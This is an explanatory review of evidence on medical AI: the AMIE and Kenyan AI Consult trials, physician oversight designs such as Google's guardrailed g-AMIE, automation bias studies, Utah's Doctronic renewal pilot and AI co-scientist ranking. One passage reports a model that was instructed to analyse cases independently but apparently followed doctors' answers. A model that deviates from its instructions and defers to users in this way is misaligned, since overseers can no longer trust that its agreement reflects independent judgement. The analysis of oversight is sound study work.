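Patients' attitudes towards AI improved after the chat and stayed that way after they saw the doctor. But fewer than half felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it was honest and trustworthy. Patients also knew a physician was watching, which may have changed how they behaved and what they reported.

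The study is good evidence that a clinic can run this kind of interview under close supervision and that most patients who volunteer for it will like it. A trial with a comparison group is needed to find out whether they recover sooner.

### The Kenyan trial of AI Consult

A trial in Kenya had such a group. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 at 16 clinics that Penda Health, a private company, runs in and around Nairobi. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, so clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, provide much of its primary care, often with no senior colleague to consult.

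AI Consult is part of the clinics' electronic medical record. While the clinical officer fills in the notes, the software sends them to OpenAI's GPT-4o without the patient's name and shows the officer a coloured signal. Green means no problem, yellow means a minor one and red means a critical one. The officer can read the advice, copy parts of it into the record or ignore it, but the patient never sees the advice.

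The researchers randomised the 103 clinical officers instead of the patients. If they had randomised patients, an officer would have remembered the tool's advice about one child's fever when treating the next child without it, which would have made the tool's effect harder to measure. 52 officers had AI Consult throughout, and 51 used the same record with the feature turned off. Each officer's patients form a cluster, which is why the trial is called cluster-randomised.

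The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or a life-threatening event. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the panel knew which group the officer was in. This outcome is much closer to patient benefit than anything in the AMIE study, but it isn't purely a measure of health, because an inappropriate prescription counts as a failure even if the patient recovers.

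Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had AI Consult and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers didn't. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 means lower odds of failure with AI Consult, so the adjusted result favours the tool, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with it. Neither difference is statistically significant.

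#### Why adjustment reversed the result

An uneven split of patients between clinics can explain the reversal. For example, one clinic might see sicker patients and have a failure rate of 4% without AI and 3% with it, while a second clinic has rates of 1% and 0.8%. If the officers with AI see 3,000 patients at the first clinic and 1,000 at the second, they have 98 failures in 4,000 patients, or 2.5%. If the officers without AI see 1,000 at the first and 3,000 at the second, they have 70 failures in 4,000, or 1.8%. The officers with AI then have a higher failure rate overall, even though their rate is lower at each clinic.

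Those numbers are invented, but the real trial was uneven in the same way. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with AI Consult saw 1,088 patients and the others saw 401. At Pipeline, the figures were 90 and 585. Comparing officers within the same clinic removes this problem, so the adjusted figure is better. The estimated effect favored AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so this is weaker evidence than 14 independent successes would be.

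The result still calls for some caution because its direction depends on the method of analysis. The researchers also lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other group. That difference of 32 patients is larger than the difference in failures between the groups, which was eight. If the missing patients did worse than the rest, the true result for AI is less favorable than the published one.

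### Better records and similar prescribing

The clearest gains in the trial were in the expert panel's ratings of records from 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. All three differences were far too large to be due to chance. Agweyu and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that the tool improved care as well as documentation.

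The evidence for better documentation is strong, but the evidence for better care is much less so. Officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so the panel was partly rating text that GPT-4o had written. Where the researchers counted what officers actually did, the differences mostly disappeared:

| What officers did | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed antibiotics to patients with fever | 76% | 79% |
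| Used antibiotics correctly in patients with fever | 42% | 46% |
| Newly diagnosed high blood pressure | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| Started treatment after that diagnosis | 17% | 24% |
| Diagnosed malnutrition in the young children assessed | 38% | 36% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and some of the groups were small (only 315 patients had fever, for example). But if the treatment plans had really become much better, some sign should have appeared here. The only significant difference was in the opposite direction, with officers using AI Consult classifying fewer patients as at risk of diabetes (50% against 54%). Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool had already identified some of these patients as diabetic. The difference could also be due to chance, since the researchers tested many outcomes without correcting for the number of tests.

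Clinical officers' reactions to the advice may explain part of the weak effect. The panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged about 92% to be mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of the 1,000 cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the panel considered their choice unjustified in 71.6%. The trial therefore measured the effect of GPT-4o's advice as busy officers actually used it, which is the right measure for a clinic thinking of buying the tool. It provides less evidence about what the advice could do if officers followed it more closely.

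The model's fees were about four US cents per patient, and antibiotic spending was about 15 cents per patient lower with AI Consult after adjustment (interval 4 to 25 cents). That saving would cover the model's fees but not necessarily the software, training and support. The researchers chose the cost analysis after the trial, so it needs confirmation. Consultations lasted a median of 11 minutes in both groups, and patients were equally satisfied.

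An earlier study at Penda Health, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) by Korom and colleagues, had raised expectations. It covered 39,849 visits and tested a nearly identical version of the tool. In *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds*, Muriuki (2025) reports that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study's conference abstract, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2026), lists OpenAI among the researchers' affiliations. The later trial was more independent because the Gates Foundation paid for it and OpenAI had no part in the design or analysis. However, OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice, and two of the trial's researchers hold stock options in Penda.

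Clinicians can make fewer errors without a clear effect on patients, because most primary care patients recover anyway. An error in treating high blood pressure may do its damage ten years later, long after the second phone call. But a headline such as the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports a surrogate outcome, and the outcome the trial was designed to test didn't clearly improve.

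### What a null result leaves open

The Kenyan trial was inconclusive about whether AI Consult makes a difference to patients. The confidence interval for the odds ratio includes both 1, which means no effect, and 0.60, which would be a large benefit. In absolute terms, Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

To show equivalence, researchers must decide before the trial how large a difference would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval falls within that margin. If they had accepted up to two extra failures per 1,000 patients, the adjusted result would pass this test for harm, since the upper end of its interval is one extra failure. But the trial had no preset margin, and one chosen after seeing the result proves little because anyone can pick a margin that fits.

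The evidence against harm also depends heavily on the model's statistical adjustment. Without it, the raw counts give an odds ratio of 1.08, with an interval from about 0.81 to 1.43, which includes a substantial increase in failures. The adjusted estimate is still the better one, because it accounts for the uneven clinics.

The trial provides very little information about severe harm. In the AI group, 14 patients died or went into hospital, compared with 17 in the other group. The adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 has an interval from 0.30 to 1.94, so the true effect could range from a 70% reduction in the odds to nearly a doubling. Independent reviewers linked none of the serious events to the tool. The paper's summary describes the assistance as "safe", but its discussion warns against reading the lack of a difference as proof of equal safety.

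### How many patients a trial needs

The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit, as its researchers acknowledge. They designed it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Few medical treatments have so large an effect, and a tool that only gives advice probably won't.

Two conventions determine how many patients a trial needs. The first is a two-sided 5% test, which means that if the tool has no effect, a significant result in either direction will appear only 5% of the time. The second is 80% power, which means that if the tool really has the assumed effect, the trial will detect it four times out of five. The number of patients in each group is then approximately:

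n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool, and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which comes from the two conventions. Because the difference between the rates is squared in the denominator, halving it roughly quadruples the number of patients. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.6%, the bracket is 0.0196 + 0.0157 = 0.0353 and the denominator is 0.000016, which gives about 17,000 patients per group.

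A cluster trial needs more patients, because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. A hundred patients of one officer provide less information than a hundred patients of a hundred different officers. Researchers correct for this by multiplying the sample size by a design effect, which Agweyu and colleagues assumed to be 1.5.

| Fall in treatment failure | Patients per group | With a design effect of 1.5 |
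|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| 2.0% to 1.6% | 17,000 | 26,000 |
| 2.0% to 1.8% | 73,000 | 110,000 |

The Kenyan trial had about 4,700 patients per group, and running it for longer with the same staff would have added limited statistical power. The design effect equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per officer and ρ measures how alike one officer's patients are. With 90 patients per officer, a design effect of 1.5 implies that ρ is about 0.0056. As m grows, so does the design effect, and the effective sample size levels off at the number of officers in each group divided by ρ, or roughly 9,000 independent patients per group. Under these assumptions, the trial's 103 officers could not provide the 17,000 needed to detect a fall to 1.6%, however many patients they treated, so a trial able to detect it would need more officers.

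The same formula shows why the earlier Penda study and the trial don't contradict each other. Suppose every treatment failure came from a diagnostic error and the tool prevented 16% of those errors. The failure rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.7%, and before allowing for clustering, a trial would need around 28,000 patients per group to detect the difference. If only a quarter of failures came from diagnostic errors, which seems more realistic, the rate would fall only to 1.92% and the trial would need about 470,000 patients per group.

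Researchers could run smaller trials by studying patients who are more likely to do badly, such as older people who have just left hospital or children with severe pneumonia. If the failure rate were 20% instead of 2%, detecting the same relative improvement, a fall to 16%, would take only about 1,400 patients per group. However, the result might not apply to the ordinary clinic, where most of the tool's users would be. Researchers could also follow patients for longer than two weeks, so that errors in managing high blood pressure or diabetes would have time to affect patients' health.

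The trial also has limits that a larger sample wouldn't remove. Penda's clinics are urban and private and already audit their clinicians' work, so there may have been less room for improvement than in a rural public clinic. Officers with and without the tool worked in the same buildings and could share what they learned, which would make the two groups more alike. A newer model than GPT-4o might give better advice, but better advice would help only if officers followed it.

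### Google's randomised study with Included Health

Google's study with Included Health could supply the comparison group that the Boston study of AMIE lacked. It was awaiting approval from an ethics board when Schaekermann and Chen announced it in February 2026. The study would recruit consenting patients across the US who seek care online.

The announcement doesn't give the number of patients or the main outcome, which will largely determine what the study can show. Google's researchers write that they want to learn about the system's helpfulness and safety, which could be measured by anything from patient surveys to hospital admissions. Brodeur and colleagues cite earlier work in which having patients talk to a language model before seeing a specialist made consultations more efficient and improved how patients and doctors perceived the coordination of care. A trial of a few thousand people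 can detect such gains, which are worthwhile for a crowded clinic. In online care, as in the Kenyan clinics, probably few patients have a bad outcome within two weeks, so detecting better health will require tens of thousands of patients or a group at much higher risk.

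## What a supervising clinician can catch

Developers of medical AI usually name a supervising clinician as their main safeguard. The protection this gives depends on when the clinician reviews the AI's work, what she can see and how much time she has.

### Four arrangements

Approval before action means that nothing the AI proposes takes effect until a clinician signs off on it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* gives the example of K Health, an online clinic whose chatbot interviews patients and drafts possible diagnoses and treatments. No prescription goes out until a clinician has reviewed the case.

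Under live monitoring, the AI talks to the patient while a clinician follows the conversation and can step in. Supervisors monitored AMIE this way in the Boston clinic study. The telehealth company Alan monitors its chat agent, Mo, less closely. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over, so a patient may read bad advice minutes before the doctor does.

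In later review, the AI acts first and clinicians read a sample of the records afterwards. This audit can reveal what kinds of mistake the system makes if the sample is large enough. Suppose a system makes one serious error per 1,000 patients, and auditors read 500 of its 10,000 records. About ten patients have been affected by a serious error, but the auditors have a 61% chance of finding none of these errors.

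With no routine review, a clinician looks only after somebody complains or gets hurt. Consumer chatbots work this way.

### Google's asynchronous design

In July 2025, Google's researchers published a test of g-AMIE ("guardrailed" AMIE), a version of AMIE they built for approval before action. g-AMIE takes the patient's history but withholds individual advice, which the researchers define as a diagnosis or any recommendation tailored to that patient. A second agent reads every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains such advice. When one patient actor asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE answered that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities at that time.

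After the interview, g-AMIE writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. The overseeing physician sees both beside the full transcript. She can edit both before she either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. She can do all this hours after the interview.

In the Alphabet-funded test, patient actors played each of 60 scenarios by text with g-AMIE, an early-career PCP, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold advice. Twenty PCPs with more experience then reviewed the notes and messages without knowing who had taken the history.

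g-AMIE kept to the rule against advice in 90% of consultations, about as often as the nurses and assistants (92%) and more often than the PCPs (72%). It covered 64% of the listed red flags, against 40% and 52% for the two human groups. The overseers accepted its message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 scenarios. The comparison is hard on the humans, because doctors don't normally hold back a diagnosis.

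The overseeing physicians' review added little to g-AMIE's diagnoses. Independent raters judged that the edits improved the diagnosis in four scenarios and made it worse in 13. They also judged that the physicians had not edited the patient message appropriately in 43% of scenarios. Some of this may be statistical, since a good draft has more room to get worse than better, and some may be because the physicians had no training for the task. The physicians did consistently correct details that g-AMIE had invented, which are easy to check against a transcript.

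### Does a responsible clinician make the system safe?

A supervising doctor can protect a patient from an AI's error only if she can recognise the error, has information that the AI didn't supply, has time to use it, and can still change what happens to the patient. The argument for relying on her is that she is licensed and answers for the decision, so she has every reason to check the draft, and the patient should get care at least as good as she would have given alone. But legal responsibility doesn't guarantee any of those four conditions, and she can be liable for a mistake that she had no real chance of noticing.

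#### Recognising the error

Planting errors is the most direct way to test whether doctors notice them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Half received the original recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

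Physicians offered sound chatbot advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Using the chatbot was optional, and about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

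This is the best recent evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong. The trial may overstate the harm because it had no group without AI. Good advice probably raised the first group's score, so part of the 14-point gap comes from help the second group didn't get. Real systems also make serious errors in far fewer than three of every six cases, but doctors who rarely see errors may be less alert to them.

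Experience only partly protects clinicians from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, correct readings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Trusting a wrong recommendation less doesn't always stop clinicians from accepting it, either. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted the wrong recommendations less than the right ones but still accepted half of them.

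Citations meant to help doctors check an answer can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each, first alone and then with an AI assistant that cited its sources. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the assistant. In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and the assistant gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for the wrong answer in the cited sources, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a source supported it.

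The counts are small, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random. Wrong answers that are nearly right tend to have better-looking sources, and they would persuade more doctors even without those sources. Still, a doctor who checks the sources and finds apparent support has done what a careful reviewer is supposed to do.

Warnings seem to help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a second randomised trial with planted errors, in which 72 physicians trained in AI worked with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. One group also saw the chatbot's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average of three other models' ratings. That group scored 7.6 points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9). But the traffic light is also AI output, so it will show green if all three models make the same mistake as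 the chatbot.

Another remedy is to hide bad advice from clinicians. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), withholding inaccurate predictions restored part of the accuracy that clinicians had lost, but they then produced more false negatives, perhaps because they took the absence of a warning as reassurance.

Doctors can also trust AI too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI model was more accurate than 78% of them on one standard measure, yet their readings did not improve on average with its help because they gave its output too little weight.

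#### Information the AI didn't supply

The overseers in Google's study worked from g-AMIE's interview with the patient. They could use the transcript to catch a symptom in the note that the patient had never mentioned, but they had no answers to questions g-AMIE hadn't asked. If it had interviewed the retired joiner without asking about his medicines, the transcript wouldn't mention nitrofurantoin, and the overseer would have to notice the gap herself. Since so many AI errors are omissions, this is a serious weakness of remote sign-off. The arrangement in AMIE's clinic study provides a much better check, because a doctor who sees the patient the next day can ask again and listen to his chest.

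A doctor's independent judgement is also valuable, and doctors are often told to form their own view before consulting an AI. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomised 70 physicians to consult a customised GPT-4 either before or after giving their own answers. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. The other group scored 75% before seeing it and 82% afterwards. The difference between 85% and 82% could be chance, but the AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps.

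The result is mildly surprising, but it probably depends on the quality of the AI. The model alone scored 87% (90% in the paper's abstract), and nobody had planted errors, so deferring to it was usually right. With a less accurate model, the doctors who answered first might well have done better than the others. The researchers also saw signs that when the doctor answered first, the model's analysis followed the doctor's answers, even though it was instructed to analyse the case before considering them, and in that situation agreement between doctor and model is weak evidence that either is right.

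#### Time

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. At that rate, a physician can review about five cases in the time three consultations would take, which is a useful saving but not enough for one doctor to supervise hundreds of conversations a day. The overseers also said reviewing and editing took considerable effort, partly because g-AMIE's notes were long.

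Other studies have found no clear time saving. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies and found a difference with an interval from about four minutes faster to five minutes slower. Checking takes time, so a clinic that buys an AI system to save time will be tempted to check less.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested how time pressure affects experts' use of AI advice. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with AI predictions, and had limited time for half of the images. They abandoned a correct estimate for wrong AI advice at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger because the experts relied more on the AI. Estimating a percentage is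 a narrow task, so the result may not apply to reviewing a four-page note, which a doctor short of time might not finish reading.

#### Power to change the outcome

g-AMIE's overseers could send the message or request a follow-up, and in interviews some of them said this was too little. They wanted to contact the patient directly or escalate the case. Delay limits them further. If a patient describes crushing chest pain at ten in the evening and the doctor reads the transcript at eight the next morning, even a perfect review comes too late.

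Asynchronous review therefore suits problems that can wait, and the AI has to recognise urgent ones on its own. The researchers' definition of individual advice includes telling someone to call an ambulance, so a real service would need an exception for emergencies.

### What a reviewer leaves behind

Suppose an AI system makes recommendations for 1,000 patients and 4% of them contain a harmful error. A reviewer who catches 70% of the errors finds 28 of the 40, and 12 patients, or 1.2%, still receive bad advice. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

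The 70% is an average across errors that vary in how easy they are to notice. Perhaps 30 of the 40 are conspicuous, such as a tenfold overdose, and she catches 27 of those. The other ten are hard to see, such as an omitted question, and she catches one. If all 40 had been conspicuous, she would have missed only four, and the remaining error rate would be 0.4%.

Now suppose the developer halves the model's error rate, mostly by removing conspicuous errors, so that 10 conspicuous and 10 hidden errors remain. The reviewer catches nine of the conspicuous errors and one of the hidden ones, so 10 patients still receive bad advice, only slightly fewer than the 12 before, even though the model makes half as many errors. The reviewer's catch rate has dropped from 70% to 50%, although she works as carefully as ever.

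A reviewer can also introduce errors. Of the 1,000 recommendations, 960 were right. If she wrongly changes more than 28 of those 960, about 3%, she creates more errors than she removes.

Clinicians catch a smaller share of errors when they have less time to review. Nobody has measured how fast that share falls for AI medical advice, but the table shows one possible pattern for the original 1,000 recommendations.

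| Minutes per case | Reviewer's hours | Errors caught | Patients with bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | 70% | 12 |
| 3 | 50 | 40% | 24 |
| 1 | 17 | 10% | 36 |

If a doctor spends one minute on each case, the clinic can still say that a doctor approves every recommendation, but the review gives patients almost no protection. The clinic could catch more errors in 50 hours by reviewing only the riskiest half of the cases, for six minutes each. If that half contained 30 of the errors, the reviewer would catch 21, leaving 19 patients with bad advice instead of 24. This works only if somebody can tell in advance which cases are risky.

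### Loss of skill

A reviewer may also catch fewer errors because she gets less practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres in August 2025. According to The Decoder, it covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI. The share of these procedures in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards, a relative fall of about a fifth.

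The study was observational, as the researchers stress in a media release from Scimex, so something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the patients or the workload. One strength of the design is that, according to The Hospitalist, colonoscopies were assigned to AI assistance at random after the AI was introduced, so doctors hadn't kept it for the difficult patients. The researchers were surprised that detection rates fell more in centres where they had started higher. They took this to mean that even highly skilled doctors are vulnerable, but rates would tend to fall anyway in a centre with an unusually good first period.

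This is reasonable evidence that skill loss can happen, but it is weak on how much skill is lost. It concerns one image-recognition system, not a language model that drafts diagnoses. If a reviewer's catch rate fell by the same fifth, from 70% to about 55%, 18 patients in 1,000 would receive bad advice instead of 12. A doctor who only signs drafts might lose more skill than the endoscopists, who still performed every procedure themselves.

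### What doctors add to a model's answer

In several experiments, doctors using AI did no better than the AI alone, though they should have if supervision works. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed up to six written cases in an hour. Those with a chatbot scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The chatbot alone scored 16 points above the unaided group. Everett and colleagues note that one suggested explanation was the physicians' lack of practice in prompting.

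Goh and colleagues then studied management, meaning decisions about tests and treatment that often have no single right answer. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, a trial led from Stanford, 46 physicians used GPT-4 along with their usual resources and 46 used only the usual resources. Both groups worked through five cases based on real patients, receiving information in stages as they would in a hospital.

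*AI Consilium* (2026) reports that physicians with GPT-4 scored higher this time but took longer, and that they did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone. *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025), the hospital's account, describes their decisions as safer. Part of the benefit may have come from the extra time, since doctors who stop to consider a second opinion also think longer about the patient. If so, a clinic that adopts the chatbot to shorten visits may lose some of that benefit.

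The dermatology study supports the same conclusion. Its published counts imply that the assistant alone was right in 87.5% of decisions, about five percentage points more than the physicians who had its help. Those physicians kept too many of their own wrong answers. Wang and colleagues also found that doctors with AI didn't consistently outperform AI alone.

### The case for more autonomy

Some researchers conclude that AI should do certain tasks without a doctor. In an article summarised by epocrates, four authors argue that AI alone may soon provide better care at five cognitive tasks than either physicians alone or physicians controlling an AI. They expect autonomous AI in some clinical work by 2030. One of the four heads an AI clinic company and another is an investor in it, so both have a commercial interest in such care.

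The experiments are weaker evidence against having a doctor supervise the model than the scores suggest. They all used written cases or questions, so the model never had to get the facts from a patient. The scores are also averages, and a doctor who makes the typical answer slightly worse may still be worth having if she stops the rare answer that would kill someone.

The stronger argument concerns patients who would otherwise get no care. Suppose the 1,000 patients in the example all need treatment, but the clinic's doctors can properly review only 600 cases. With mandatory review, about seven of the 600 receive bad advice and 400 patients wait. Without review, all 1,000 get an answer, but 40 answers are harmful. Review is better if waiting means a week with a sore knee, but the unsupervised system may well do less harm if waiting means months without blood pressure medicine.

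This argument is weaker where patients could see a doctor within a day or two. It also depends on the AI reaching people who lack care, so it doesn't justify the risks of a service that mainly saves effort for patients who already have a doctor.

Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the study of 227 radiologists, proposes that AI read the cases it is confident about and that clinicians handle the rest. For language models, this would require far more informative confidence ratings than the chatbots gave in the psychiatric triage test.

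### Utah's prescription renewals

Renewing a prescription is a good candidate for autonomy because a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which the company Doctronic's AI system can renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the system can renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new one, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

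A patient confirms their identity on a website and answers the chatbot's questions about their medicines and medical history. The system then checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it can send the renewal to a local pharmacy if it finds no problem, and otherwise transfers the patient to a Doctronic doctor. In the first of the pilot's three phases, however, a licensed practitioner has to authorise every request. Utah has so far tested the system only with this prior approval.

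In May, the state published results for the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The system escalated the other 28% of cases, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. At these rates, the system would recommend 720 renewals per 1,000 requests, and physicians would disagree with about 65 that would have gone straight to the pharmacy if the system had been acting alone.

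How bad that would be depends on why the physicians disagreed. For example, a doctor might want a blood test before renewing a drug that is very likely still safe. In an update about three months into the pilot, the Utah office wrote that Doctronic had classed the reported disagreements as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers found ways somebody might abuse the system, though the office thought harm to typical users was unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

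The 91% measures how often Doctronic's own physicians agreed with the AI, not how accurate it was, and the sample was small. If the physicians saw the recommendation before deciding, some of their agreement may be automation bias. A better test would have independent doctors decide on the same requests without seeing the AI's answer, and would include some requests that nobody should approve. It would also record how often ordinary clinics renew a prescription they shouldn't, since that is the care the system would replace. Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has begun an independent review.

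Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The office replied that physicians review every recommendation during the first phase. That is a fair answer for current patients, but the board's concern applies more strongly to the later phases, when the system is supposed to relieve doctors of that work.

The information available to the system may matter more than its reasoning. In May the office examined whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the benefits of such access with the information that clinicians elsewhere usually have when they renew a prescription. If the joiner asked for more nitrofurantoin, a pharmacy database would confirm that his prescription was valid but wouldn't show that he had developed a cough since his doctor wrote it. A chatbot that asked about new symptoms might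 discover the cough, which a busy clinic that renews with one click might miss.

Doctronic's earlier evidence came from a different task. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that in the company's own study, its AI reached the same diagnosis as clinicians in four out of five urgent-care video or phone cases and proposed a compatible treatment plan in 99%. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he would like the system to take over many routine tasks, including ordering tests and analysing the results. Good results with renewals would be weak evidence that the system could do those tasks well, because they would require it to work out for itself what might be wrong with the patient.

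## How AI co-scientists generate and select hypotheses

A scientific hypothesis is a claim that an experiment or observation could show to be wrong. "Inflammation plays some part in lung scarring" is too vague, because almost any result would fit it. The researcher who studies the retired joiner's disease needs a claim specific enough to test, such as "this approved drug, at a dose patients can tolerate, cuts the collagen that cultured lung cells produce by at least a third".

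Generating hypotheses, selecting which to test, running the experiments and interpreting the results are separate tasks, and a system can be good at one and poor at another. A language model can easily write hundreds of hypotheses, but a laboratory may have room to test only five, so much of a co-scientist's value depends on how well it selects among them.

Google's Co-Scientist, Robin (from the San Francisco non-profit FutureHouse) and Kosmos (from the company Edison Scientific) divide the work with people differently.

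| Job | Co-Scientist | Robin | Kosmos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | People | People name a disease | People supply a goal and a dataset |
| Generating | System, and people can add ideas | System | System |
| Selecting | System ranks, experts choose | System ranks, people choose | System |
| Testing | People, in the laboratory | People, in the laboratory | System, on existing data |
| Interpreting | People | System, with instructions and checks from people | System, and people judge the report |

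### Google's Co-Scientist, step by step

The scientist describes a goal in ordinary language, in anything from a single sentence to a long document with hundreds of papers attached. Co-Scientist turns the goal into a plan that lists constraints, such as "approved drugs only", and criteria for a good hypothesis. By default, a hypothesis has to fit the goal and be plausible, new, testable and safe. A Supervisor agent then divides the work among six other agents. In the published tests, all the agents ran on Gemini 2.0, which Google has since replaced.

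The Generation agent writes the first hypotheses. It may search the web for papers and build on their findings, or simulate a debate among experts and write down the resulting idea. It can also break a distant goal into smaller assumptions that can be tested one at a time.

The Reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer. It first does a quick review without web access and rejects ideas with obvious flaws. The rest get a full review with a literature search. A deeper check splits each hypothesis into its assumptions and examines them separately. If the lung researcher's drug could never reach the lungs at a useful dose, this check should detect the problem. The literature search greatly affects novelty ratings. When Gottweis and colleagues gave the agent already published ideas, it rated their novelty at 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it.

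Hypotheses then enter a tournament run by the Ranking agent, which compares them in pairs. The Proximity agent measures how similar they are, so that duplicates can be removed and similar hypotheses compared with each other. The Evolution agent writes new versions of the top-ranked hypotheses, for example by combining two or simplifying one to make it easier to test. It never overwrites the original, so a revision that makes a good hypothesis worse can't replace it without first beating it in the tournament.

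The Meta-review agent reads the reviews and debates and summarises recurring criticisms. Co-Scientist adds this summary to the other agents' instructions for the next round, so they can respond to past mistakes without retraining. When the run ends, the same agent writes an overview of the best hypotheses, with suggested experiments and the names of experts who might review them.

Scientists can change the goal during the run, criticise hypotheses or enter their own. For one of the leukaemia studies, an expert spent less than an hour writing the goal and about three hours reviewing the results. Google DeepMind (2026) has since opened the system to individual researchers through an experimental tool called Hypothesis Generation.

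### What an Elo rating measures

Co-Scientist's tournament ranks hypotheses using Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each new hypothesis starts at 1,200. It gains points when it wins a match and loses points when it is defeated, and it gains more for beating a higher-rated opponent.

Suppose the lung researcher's run has a new hypothesis, A, at 1,200 and an established one, B, at 1,400. The ratings imply that A has this chance of winning:

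P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((1,400 − 1,200)/400)) = 1 / (1 + 3.16) ≈ 0.24

If A wins, its rating rises by a fixed step multiplied by the difference between the result, 1, and the expected result, 0.24. With a step of 32, a common choice in chess, the rise is 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, so A moves to 1,224 and B falls to 1,376. If A loses, which was the more likely outcome, its rating drops by only about 8 points.

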